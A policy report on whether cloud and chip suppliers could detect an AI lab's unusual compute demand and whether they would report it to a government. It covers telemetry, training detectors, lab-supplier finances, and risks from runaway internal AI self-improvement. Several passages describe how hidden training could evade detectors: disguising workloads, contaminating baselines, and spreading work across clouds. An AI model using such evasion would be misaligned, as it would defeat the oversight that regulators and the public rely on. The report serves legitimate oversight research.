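# Whether cloud providers and chip suppliers would report an AI lab's unusual demand for computing power

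## Who supplies AI labs with computing power, and why their silence could matter

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, which operators install by the tens of thousands in data centers and link together to work on one task. A frontier lab, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that develops the most capable models, uses compute to train new models, answer customers' requests, and run experiments on how to build the next model. Most labs don't own enough chips for all of this, so they rent or buy most of their compute from a small number of companies that sell computing power or the chips that provide it.

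If a lab began using compute in an unexpected way, these suppliers might be the first outsiders to notice. It is much less clear whether they would tell a government. That depends partly on technology and partly on money, contracts and law, especially in the United States, where most of the labs and suppliers are.

### How a lab obtains compute

AI labs usually rent their computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud companies could help regulators oversee AI, explains that a data center for frontier AI requires a very large upfront investment and that big operators have economies of scale that a lab on its own does not. The biggest operators are the hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing of every kind. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller and mainly rent out AI chips.

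Anthropic's arrangements are the easiest to follow because the company published a share prospectus in October 2026. It rents computing power from all three hyperscalers. Forlini (2026), citing the prospectus in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which owns a large stock of Nvidia chips.

A lab can also lease a dedicated data center. Anthropic's version is called Anthropic Direct. Partner companies secure the land, power and building, then manage the site, while Anthropic leases the compute inside it. Anthropic expects this arrangement to supply a growing share of its compute, and uses it partly to depend less on cloud companies that compete with it.

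Some companies run their own data centers with chips they have bought or designed. Google is the clearest case. It designs its own AI chip, the TPU, runs the data centers that house it, and has a frontier lab, Google DeepMind. A surge in research at DeepMind would not go through an outside cloud company. Heim and colleagues anticipated this problem and argued that an AI company should not be able to escape oversight by classifying its computing use as internal.

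All of these routes depend on chip designers. Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies that rent them out, so it may know a cloud company's order in detail but the final user's needs only second-hand. For example, the Nvidia chips that Anthropic uses at SpaceX belong to SpaceX. Broadcom deals more directly with Anthropic. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, a profile for investors, describes an agreement under which Broadcom will design and supply about 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity to Anthropic from 2027 through 2031 (the industry measures large data centers by the electricity they draw). *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom also leases equipment to Anthropic and lends it money for the rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the loans are notes on which interest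 compounds, so Anthropic does not pay the interest in cash as it falls due. Because Broadcom is Anthropic's lessor and lender as well as its chip supplier, it has good reason to follow Anthropic's plans.

One lab can therefore have half a dozen suppliers at once. Anthropic has written software to assign work among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at different clouds, and each supplier sees only its own part of that work.

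### Why an unusual order could interest a government

The main reason is that AI may speed up AI research itself. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide that research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI systems can already do some of the work at each stage. As they take over more of it, a feedback loop becomes possible in which AI systems improve the software, producing a more capable system that finds further improvements. Human researchers are scarce and take years to train, whereas copies of an AI researcher could work in parallel around the clock, as long as there were chips to run them on.

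That last condition makes the loop depend on the suppliers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, describes the extreme case, in which AI systems design their own successors and the pace of progress is "determined entirely by the availability of compute", or by how fast the systems find efficiencies. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has 500 researchers who can each run two experiments at a time. If AI agents could design and supervise 10,000 at a time, the lab would run out of chips long before it ran out of experiments worth trying. It would then have to order more compute or take some away from its paying customers.

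The labs are open about this aim. The blogger Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus closely and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Anthropic's essay uses the same phrase for a future stage when models build and train their successors. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had developed an automated "research intern", and it wants an automated researcher by March 2028, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). In the same month, Anthropic said that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that Claude could complete most of a given task from a general instruction under human supervision.

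It is harder to establish how much faster all this makes a lab. Anthropic's engineers were each merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

A government might care about such a speed-up even if it broke no law. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else can use them, and they think competition may lead labs to release less. They fear that a runaway version of the feedback loop inside one company could let it gain enough power to disrupt democratic institutions without anyone outside detecting it. Chan and colleagues add that a lab with few human researchers would have few people in a position to object.

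A product on the market attracts scrutiny. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that internal use "generates no such signals", and information comes out only when the company chooses to disclose it. Governments therefore rely heavily on what labs report about themselves. Heim and colleagues doubted that governments could depend on these reports, since labs have growing incentives to obscure the results.

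Even an honest lab may be slow to notice that its research is speeding up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reasonably argues that labs are best placed to measure the early signs, such as the share of code that AI agents write or the number of experiments they run. Yet when Anthropic amended its prospectus on 2 November 2026, it admitted that it had in the past failed to notice promptly that its own research had sped up a great deal. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the admission in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). Anthropic added that it might soon reach the threshold for AI-driven acceleration in its own safety policy, though it judged that no existing model had crossed it. The episode weakens the case for depending on the lab alone, but it is no evidence that a supplier would have noticed sooner, because a supplier has far less information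 than the lab does.

A lab's use of computing power is a second source of evidence, and it leaves traces outside the lab. Heim and colleagues describe cloud companies as a possible "first line of detection" for violations of AI rules. Chan and colleagues include the way a company distributes its compute among the measures that governments could collect in confidence. Anthropic's essay is less hopeful, stating that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos." But that statement concerns labs in different countries checking on one another from a distance, and a company that owns the building and bills the lab is much closer to the lab's activity. Other possible witnesses include employees, who can talk, and the outside evaluators that some labs now admit.

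Some experts doubt that the loop will run as fast as the labs suggest. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that developers have for years used each generation of models to help build the next, and that past attempts to have AI train and improve new AI systems brought only minor gains. Anthropic found that once Claude was writing much more code, human review of that code became the new bottleneck. Chan and colleagues mention that a shortage of compute could also slow the loop.

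If chips are what hold a lab back, as this last objection holds, its research will speed up more slowly, but it will have to order more from its suppliers, who will be able to see the increase. If the gains come instead from better algorithms, the lab gets more out of the chips it already has and may never place an unusual order. Suppliers can therefore help detect acceleration that consumes a lot of compute, which need not be the fastest or most dangerous kind.

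### Flagging, staying silent and concealing

Unusual demand is an order or a pattern of use that differs markedly from what the supplier expected of that customer. A supplier that notices it can respond in three ways, which the following invented examples illustrate.

- Flag: the supplier tells a government before any official asks. A lab wants to double its capacity within three weeks and has no product launch that would explain the hurry, so the cloud company's chief lawyer telephones the Department of Commerce.
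- Stay silent: the supplier notices and tells no government. The same request arrives, the sales team books the revenue, the engineers find the chips, and the matter goes no further.
- Conceal: the supplier takes active steps to keep the demand from a government. An official later asks whether any AI customer has sharply changed its use of compute, and the company replies that growth has matched its forecasts, knowing that this is false.

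A supplier that truthfully answers an official's question has not flagged anything, because the government asked first. A supplier that overlooked the order has not stayed silent in this sense either, because it did not notice anything to report. An open refusal to answer is harder to classify. It withholds the facts but misleads nobody, and the official at least learns that there may be something to pursue.

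Silence is lawful where no rule requires a supplier to speak, but knowingly giving federal officials a false answer can be a crime. A reporting duty or the right question might end a supplier's silence, while concealment calls for inspections and penalties. Silence also doesn't show that a supplier would conceal anything, since a company that would never volunteer a customer's business to the authorities may still answer honestly when they ask.

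Without a rule requiring suppliers to report unusual orders, a supplier will report one only if several people act. Someone has to notice the order and doubt the innocent explanations, such as a new product, a large new client or a wish to secure chips before a rival does. That person has to get their concern past the sales team to the lawyers. The lawyers have to find an agency that wants the information, and the executives have to accept the risk of an angry customer or a lawsuit. If any of them refuses, the order goes unreported. Most of the benefit of reporting would go to the public rather than to the supplier taking these risks.

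The contracts give suppliers little reason to ask questions. Anthropic must pay three large cloud companies at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). A supplier might also prefer to keep what it learns to itself. Anthropic warned investors that the same cloud companies, which own shares in it and compete with it, may "gain insight" into its compute needs and use that knowledge in their own strategies. Even Heim and colleagues, who want cloud companies to take a larger role in oversight, do not rely on voluntary reporting; they define reporting as providing information that laws or regulations require.

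Although suppliers stay silent by default, one could have its own motives for reporting a lab's unusual demand. Whether it would do so depends on four questions.

1. Can the supplier see it? Usage records, which cover such things as quantity, timing and billing, may reveal that a lab is using more compute without revealing why.
2. Does it want to tell? A warning could cost the supplier a customer and lower the value of its shares in the lab, though it could also hurt a competitor or please a government that buys from the supplier.
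3. May it tell? Contracts and privacy law can forbid a supplier to pass on what it knows about a customer, even when it would like to.
4. Must it tell? A government can demand information about a particular customer, or a law can require suppliers to report certain events without waiting for a demand.

The order matters because if the answer to the first question is no, the others don't need answering. A legal duty can overcome a supplier's reluctance, and a well-drafted one can override a promise of confidentiality, but no duty can make a supplier report something it cannot observe.

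## What a supplier can see, and what would count as unusual

A cloud company can learn a good deal about a lab's work without reading its code, because billing the lab, keeping the machines running and bringing in enough electricity all produce records. From these records, the company can tell fairly well how much computing the lab does, but much less about its purpose, which is what would interest a government.

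### Six signals and who has them

Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and interviewed six providers in late 2023 and early 2024. They found that providers already keep billing data, such as the hardware a customer requested and the hours it used. Providers also collect data on the power and network use of each cluster (a group of linked computers that can work on one task) to maintain the service. Some record how busy individual chips are. Providers typically cannot keep or inspect a customer's code, data or training settings, because they deliberately design their services to prevent it.

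The table applies these findings to six signals. Heim and colleagues surveyed only cloud companies, so the entries for landlords and chip designers are inferences from what each controls.

| Signal | Hyperscaler | Neocloud | Landlord of a dedicated site | Chip designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New orders | Those placed with it | Those placed with it | Requests for space and power | Direct sales and cloud companies' orders |
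| Reserved capacity | Yes | Yes | Space and power only | Chips delivered, often without the final user |
| Chip utilisation | Often | Often | Only if it also runs the machines | No |
| Power draw | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the whole building | No |
| Network traffic | Volume and pattern | Volume and pattern | Little | No |
| Cluster layout | Yes | Yes | In outline | Sometimes, from the order |

New orders are the most visible signal, but labs place them far in advance. Anthropic secures compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Most orders therefore reflect what a lab expects to need a year or more later, so a request for chips within weeks is better evidence that something has just changed.

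The capacity a lab reserves limits how much computing it can do. If it holds 100,000 chips for 30 days, it has 72 million chip-hours, and no job it ran on them that month can have used more. Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate compute accounting, and they think customers would find it very hard to falsify the billing data behind it. Chip designers lack this data. Heim and Egan (2023) pointed out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that a seller cannot monitor how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, while a cloud company continues to see how much computing each customer uses.

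A large training run keeps utilisation, the share of a chip's capacity in use, fairly constant. When chips serve customers, utilisation is more likely to rise and fall with users' daily activity. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on data centers and the electricity grid, predicts such daily cycles at sites near users.

During training, the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together about once a second, as they calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. Chips that process customers' requests have no common rhythm, because the requests arrive and finish at different times.

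Network traffic also differs between training a model and answering requests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that chips training one model on separate batches of data must keep sharing their results, while chips answering separate requests don't have to. Heim and colleagues add that a training run exchanges little data with the internet.

Cluster layout is the simplest clue to a lab's plans. A lab that asks for tens of thousands of chips on one very fast network probably intends to train a large model. It could also use the cluster to serve its own customers, so the layout only shows what the lab is equipped to do.

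### Telling research from serving customers

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether an outsider can distinguish training from inference (running a finished model to produce answers). In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine routine readings that Nvidia's chips report once a second, including temperature, power and memory use. They trained a program on readings from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. It identified training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training. The method does not slow the chips or require access to the customer's code or data.

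Whoever controls a machine can forge these readings. A cloud company normally controls the underlying system, so forgery is less of a risk for it than for an outside inspector. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia chip. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models new to their program.

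An electricity meter for a whole building may be enough to detect AI training. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data center's electricity use and searched it for the repeating pattern that training produces. Their method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate, using a meter that takes only two readings a second. It still found the run when training made up a fifth of the AI load. However, these results come from a simulation, and any other machinery with a similar cycle would also set off the alarm.

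A lab could try to disguise its training, but the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%. A lab that is breaking no rule has little reason to accept that slowdown.

This level of accuracy is good enough for a supplier that only wants to know for itself what its customers are running, but it may be too low for a report to a government. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate could be prohibitive, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer. The tests they reviewed also used more uniform software than a commercial cloud does. Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines had eight chips, while a frontier cluster has tens of thousands.

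A more basic problem is that all these methods, even with better sensors, would separate training from inference, while a government would want to separate research from serving customers. Much modern research consists of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the lab adjusts the model to favour whatever scored well. Producing these attempts, called rollouts, is the same kind of computing as answering a customer. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed 60 steps of such training on a mid-sized model. Rollouts took 49% of the time, and 58% when the model wrote longer chains of reasoning.

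The machines can be interchangeable too. *ROSE* (2026) proposes running rollouts on chips that normally serve customers. It notes that an AI company's research and serving teams often work on the same inference software, which makes it natural to lend serving chips to research when rollouts surge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training system that already combined training and inference machines with a separate fleet for carrying out the model's tasks.

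AI agents that write code and design experiments run on inference, as a lab's products do. If a lab's research sped up because it was using thousands of these agents, much of the extra computing would look to a supplier like heavier customer use of those products.

### Three baselines for "unusual"

Suppliers can only judge whether demand is unusual by comparing it with something, most obviously the customer's past demand, its stated plan or the behaviour of its peers. Anthropic's purchases in 2026 are a good test of all three comparisons because they were very large and the company has disclosed many of the figures.

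A supplier can most easily judge an order against the customer's past purchases, because it has the invoices. This works for a customer whose needs grow steadily, but Anthropic's did not. According to Global Data Center Hub, the company had signed contracts to buy $54.6 billion of goods and services when 2025 ended, and by the middle of 2026 the total was about $265.6 billion. That is nearly a fivefold increase, or more than a doubling each quarter on average. The contracts run for up to 20 years, so the sums measure promised spending rather than chips in use. Even so, a supplier that treated this pace as normal would not flag an order that doubled a lab's capacity in three months.

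The deals with SpaceX show the same problem at a single supplier. SpaceX's share prospectus described payments of $1.25 billion a month, which implied a total of at least $42.5 billion. By late September the ceiling in Anthropic's filing was $84.5 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). A month later it had reached $120.5 billion, Forlini's total for all of Anthropic's deals with SpaceX between May and October. In *Anthropic and SpaceX*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated from the filings that the monthly bill will be about $3.1 billion at full delivery. Anthropic had been SpaceX's customer for only a few months, and it more than doubled its order in that time.

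The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributes Anthropic's scramble for computing power to unexpected demand for its coding and office products. An acceleration in research could also have contributed, but a supplier couldn't tell from the orders alone.

A supplier could refine the comparison by measuring a lab's compute against its revenue. If compute grew much faster, the difference might be going into research. In the third quarter of 2026, this test would have flagged Anthropic on doubtful grounds. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that the company's spending on compute rose 77.4% from the previous quarter while revenue rose 46.7%. Anthropic attributed the gap to price, having bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost considerably more than long-term ones. It says it buys such compute when demand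 is high, so even an expensive rush order, which looks like the best sign of a sudden change, can have an ordinary cause.

The second possible baseline is what the lab has said it will do. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies ask customers to declare the intended use of a large cluster, then check those declarations against technical data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a version of this on one chip. He recorded the electrical current while the chip did only its declared work, which was serving a model or sitting idle, and a program then flagged any departure from that recording. The program needed no examples of forbidden work. In a day's test it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within about three seconds, and it raised one false alarm in almost nine hours of declared work.

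The method depends on the quality of the recording. When Kimpson left out a type of declared work, the program raised constant alarms, which made the mistake obvious. But the program failed without warning when he let training into the recordings that set the alarm threshold. Adding 18 contaminated samples to 340 clean ones was enough to hide one form of training completely. A supplier would make the same kind of error if it set its baseline for a lab's normal work after research had begun to speed up, because the baseline would already include the acceleration.

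A lab's stated plan can also be too vague for a supplier to tell when demand departs from it. Anthropic admits it has underestimated its compute needs before, and a contract for "up to" $120.5 billion allows almost any level of use below that ceiling. If Mowshowitz is right that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, a steep rise in research computing would mean the plan was succeeding. The plan is a useful baseline only if the lab commits to something specific, such as the share of its chips it will use for research.

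Peers are the weakest comparison because there are few of them and they buy in very different ways. 董 reports in *合计700亿美元！SpaceX先后与Anthropic和谷歌签下大单，“算力租赁”ARR高达260亿美元* that Google agreed in June 2026 to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month. Anthropic's bill at full delivery will be more than three times as large. But Google also has its own chips and data centers, so its order from SpaceX is a poor measure of its total needs. Peers would also be a poor guide if several labs automated their research in the same year, since none would stand out.

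The stated plan is the most promising of the three because a supplier and a lab could make it precise. It would have to cover how the lab uses its chips as well as how many it rents, as a simple example shows.

### A doubling that no order shows

Suppose a lab rents one million chips from a single cloud company and uses 300,000 for research and 700,000 for customers. Its AI agents then become good enough to run far more experiments, so it doubles its research compute by moving to 600,000 chips for research and 400,000 for customers. The lab has ordered no new chips, and its bill is the same because it pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it.

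Billing data would therefore show no change. Average utilisation might barely change either, because the chips were already busy, though it could rise slightly if research used capacity that had been idle at night.

A supplier that classified the work on each chip would do better, but how much better depends on the type of research. The table shows what a perfect classifier would count in two versions of the change if half of the original research was training and half was inference. That split is a rough guess in line with the timings of Gholipour et al.

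| Number of chips | Before | After, if half the added research is training | After, if all the added research is inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually used for research | 300,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Actually used for customers | 700,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Classified as training | 150,000 | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| Classified as inference | 850,000 | 700,000 | 850,000 |

In the middle column, the classifier shows training doubling, and ordinary errors would not hide that. At Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate, it would wrongly count about 26,000 chips as training before the change and 21,000 after it, which is small compared with a shift of 150,000. In the last column, research also doubles, but the classifier shows no change. The new work in that column consists of AI agents and rollouts, which best fits a lab whose AI has started to do the research.

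A meter on the building would help less. It can detect a large training run, but this lab was already training before the change, so the meter would have detected training both before and after.

Both versions still leave one sign, because the lab now has 43% fewer chips for its customers. Unless it has become more efficient, it must answer fewer requests, slow them down or turn some users away. Less traffic would then leave the data center for customers, while the chips stayed as busy as before. A cloud company that compared the two measurements might notice. It might also hear complaints, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all use Anthropic's models as well as supplying its compute. Better software would make this sign harder to detect, because a lab that can serve the same customers with 400,000 chips can free the other 300,000 without anyone outside noticing.

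### What narrows the view further

The example favors the supplier by assuming there is only one. Suppose four companies, A to D, each supply 250,000 of the million chips. At first, A hosts 250,000 research chips and B hosts 50,000. After the change, A and B are both full of research and C hosts another 100,000. A sees no difference, and neither does D, whose chips serve customers throughout. B sees a fivefold increase in the number of its chips used for research.

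B still couldn't conclude much, because it would have seen the same increase if the lab had merely swapped the work of A and B and its total use hadn't changed. Anthropic's software for distributing work among clouds makes such moves routine. The company uses it to cut costs and avoid depending on one supplier, so a sharp shift at a single cloud may reflect only a better price elsewhere.

Suppliers could in principle combine what they know. Heim and Egan worried about customers who spread work over several clouds to stay below a reporting threshold, and they proposed a cryptographic technique that lets companies compare customer lists without revealing the rest of their records. A cloud company would learn only that a customer near the threshold was also a heavy user elsewhere. They cautioned that any sharing would have to comply with competition law. Their technique would show that a lab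 was large at several clouds, which is already widely known about Anthropic. Detecting that a lab had moved computing power from serving customers to research would require the companies to share much more detailed records.

Confidential computing runs a customer's program in a protected area of the chip and uses encryption, so the cloud company cannot read the data even while the chip is processing it. Providers do not normally inspect content, so they lose little information that they currently use. They can still see how much power the chips draw and how much the customer is billed. Heim and colleagues think the technology could also help oversight, because a lab could use it to prove a particular fact about its work without handing over its code.

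Dedicated data centers could limit what any one supplier sees. The first Anthropic Direct site began operating in 2026, and Global Data Center Hub reports that the filing names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services. When one company leases out the chips and another runs the building, they split information that a hyperscaler would hold by itself. The chip lessor knows what it delivered, the landlord knows how much electricity the building uses, and the operator knows which machines fail. Anthropic may be the only party that can see how heavily the chips are used and for what.

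If the lab also controls the software on the machines, nobody else can rely on the chips' own readings. Rahman and Tajdari treat a company that operates its own hardware as harder to monitor, in theory, than one that rents from a cloud provider. An operator who wanted independent evidence would need a physical meter.

A lab's demand is easier to judge at a dedicated site, though. The site has one tenant, so its electricity meter measures only that lab's use, whereas a shared data center's meter combines many customers. Anthropic also commits to the building first and to the chips later, when it is more certain of its needs. The chip lessor's order book should therefore be a more up-to-date guide to the lab's plans than the landlord's lease.

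### What the people on site would notice

A supplier's engineers and technicians deal with the lab every day and may know far more about its work than the invoices show. When thousands of chips train a model together, every step waits for the slowest chip, so one fault can slow the whole run. Kimpson and colleagues cite evidence that overheating chips and congested network links can cut a run's speed by tens of percent, for periods ranging from seconds to hours. When a chip serving customers fails, the lab loses little more than that chip's share of the work. A lab that moved hundreds of thousands of chips from serving customers to training would therefore probably start asking for much faster repairs, and the staff making them would know which machines had become urgent.

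Large training runs also affect the electrical equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recounts that when Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model, power use across the data center jumped by tens of megawatts in an instant. Operators have to plan for swings of that size, so a lab has good reason to warn them before it starts a much bigger run. Turning serving machines into a training cluster may also require someone to install new network cables.

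Some suppliers are also well qualified to interpret what they see. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX had trouble connecting its Colossus 1 data center to its other sites and rented it to Anthropic. SpaceX knows the weaknesses of that hardware from experience, and its staff know what training looks like because the company develops its own model, Grok. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have comparable expertise. Heim and colleagues found in interviews that cloud companies often already study their customers' patterns of use to improve the service.

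This argument is convincing for a sudden move into large-scale training, which would show up in the power supply, the network and the repair log. It is much weaker for research that runs as inference on machines the lab already uses for its products, because technicians would have no new cables to lay or unusual faults to explain. Engineers might still see that the chips were as busy as ever while customer traffic had fallen, but they would have to ask the lab why.

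## How suppliers are tied to the labs as owners, sellers and rivals

Several suppliers own shares in the labs they serve. Large investors often learn things that technicians do not, so if a supplier's engineers had to ask why a lab's machines were so busy, colleagues in other departments might already know. Most suppliers also count on the labs for future revenue, and some are building models that compete with the labs' own. For a supplier that is an owner, seller and rival at once, a lab's sudden demand for chips could increase the company's sales and the value of its investment while threatening its products.

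### Owners

Amazon and Google have the most money at stake in Anthropic. When its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offering price of $83 a share, those stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. Amazon had paid about $18 billion for its stake and Google about $33 billion, so their combined paper profit was roughly $260 billion.

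Amazon's interest is larger than 14.6%, because it also holds notes (a form of loan) that it can convert into more shares. It can convert them only while its stake is no more than 12%, a limit it chose not to waive for the share offering. If it converted all the notes, it would own 23.6% of Anthropic.

These gains already affect both companies' reported profits. The rising value of private companies, chiefly Anthropic, added $62.9 billion to Amazon's results between January and September 2026, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its stake in Anthropic.

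Other suppliers bought shares at the time of the offering. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that seven companies had completed a purchase of 313 million shares for about $26.0 billion. The buyers were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, the memory-chip maker Micron, and an arm of TSMC, which manufactures the chips that Nvidia and others design. Google bought about $10 billion of the shares, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reports that this partly met existing investment obligations. The other six together bought only about 1.5% of Anthropic, so the purchase gave each of them a much smaller financial interest in the company than Amazon or Google has.

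These shares carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the non-voting shares belong mainly to "strategic business partners" and generally become voting shares only when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. The company's founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single special share, and a separate trust can appoint a majority of the directors. Amazon therefore has $161 billion at stake in Anthropic but cannot vote for its directors.

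A supplier can still have influence through the terms of its funding. Rijo found in the contracts attached to Anthropic's prospectus that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, while Amazon's funding depends on milestones for computing capacity. These targets and milestones are blacked out in the public versions, but Google and Amazon know them. A supplier could use them as a stated plan against which to judge a lab's demand. If Anthropic reached a capacity milestone a year early, for example, Amazon would know how far ahead of plan it was, but an official reading the public contract would not.

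Suppliers have also invested heavily in OpenAI. According to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of Microsoft's quarterly report, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI at the end of 2025, counting securities that can convert into shares, and had paid $11.7 billion of the $13 billion it had promised. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion, much of it subject to later conditions, and that Nvidia would invest $30 billion. New shares issued to these investors have probably reduced Microsoft's percentage.

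Microsoft now has a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic. In the quarter that ended in June 2026, it gained $3.4 billion on OpenAI and $3.2 billion on Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*. Amazon and Nvidia have also invested in both labs. If one lab suddenly pulled ahead of the other, each of these suppliers might gain on one investment and lose on the other.

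Nvidia also invests well beyond the two labs. It spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as in the same period a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*). Nvidia said these investments focused on frontier labs, companies that finance infrastructure, and other private companies. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed", since a fall in AI spending would hurt both its chip sales and the value of its shareholdings. Amazon and Google are similarly exposed to a single company, Anthropic, as both its suppliers and its shareholders.

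### Sellers

Anthropic has promised its three main cloud companies minimum payments for years ahead. The table shows these minimums, which Sean took from the prospectus as amended in November 2026, and his averages, which assume each minimum is spread evenly over its contract.

| Cloud company | Minimum payment | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
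| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. For example, if it had spent only $100 billion with Amazon when the contract ended in 2036, it would owe another $10 billion for capacity it had never used. Anthropic can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. The Microsoft contract gives Anthropic slightly more freedom, because Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

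These contracts are large even for the companies receiving the money. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon equal about 19% of all the revenue that Amazon's cloud division had under contract at the end of September 2026. Its minimum payments to Microsoft equal about 7% of the $678 billion in contracted commercial revenue that Microsoft had yet to earn as of June 2026, according to Microsoft's annual report. However, Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are each worth more than the minimum payments Anthropic has committed to make to that company. At the offering price, Amazon's stake exceeds ten years of minimum payments by about $50 billion.

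OpenAI matters much more to Microsoft as a customer. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its contracted commercial revenue. Unconfirmed figures put Microsoft's actual revenue from OpenAI at $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, with OpenAI still owing it $6.0 billion. Constellation Research put that year's revenue for Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, at just over $100 billion. The $24.1 billion, if correct, is equal to nearly a quarter of that.

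Suppliers take on long-term obligations to meet this demand. As of June 2026, Microsoft had signed $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mainly for data centers and with terms of up to 20 years. Its contracts with commercial customers averaged only about 2.3 years. If a large lab stopped buying when its contract ended, Microsoft might have to keep paying for buildings it had leased partly to serve that lab.

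The three cloud minimums make up less than a third of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to compute and infrastructure. The rest includes its dedicated data centers. Forlini found $125.2 billion of rent for these over five years in the October version of the prospectus. Google expects to supply more capacity between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. Anthropic left this out of its table of obligations.

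Anthropic has $69.8 billion of commitments due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share offering, so it is unlikely to miss these payments soon. Over a longer period, its suppliers are relying on it to keep growing.

Some of that money comes from the suppliers. The $26.0 billion that the seven companies paid for shares equals more than a third of the commitments falling due in those 12 months. Critics call this circular financing, because a supplier's investment can return to it as revenue. Kisner said a cynic might conclude that Nvidia was generating its own demand.

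Broadcom's loans to Anthropic for chip rent can reach $42 billion. Each quarter, Anthropic can give Broadcom notes in place of the fees it owes. The interest rate is normally 9% a year, rising to 13% during what the contract calls a breach period. At the normal rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. Broadcom has also reportedly guaranteed debt tied to Anthropic's chips, which would make it liable to other lenders if Anthropic failed to pay.

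Nvidia does something similar for neoclouds. Osmonbekov reports that Nvidia's future commitments to them stood at $32 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Its credit guarantees, which are promises to pay a lender if the borrower can't, came to $118 billion. Most of that $118 billion supports a single data center project in Ohio.

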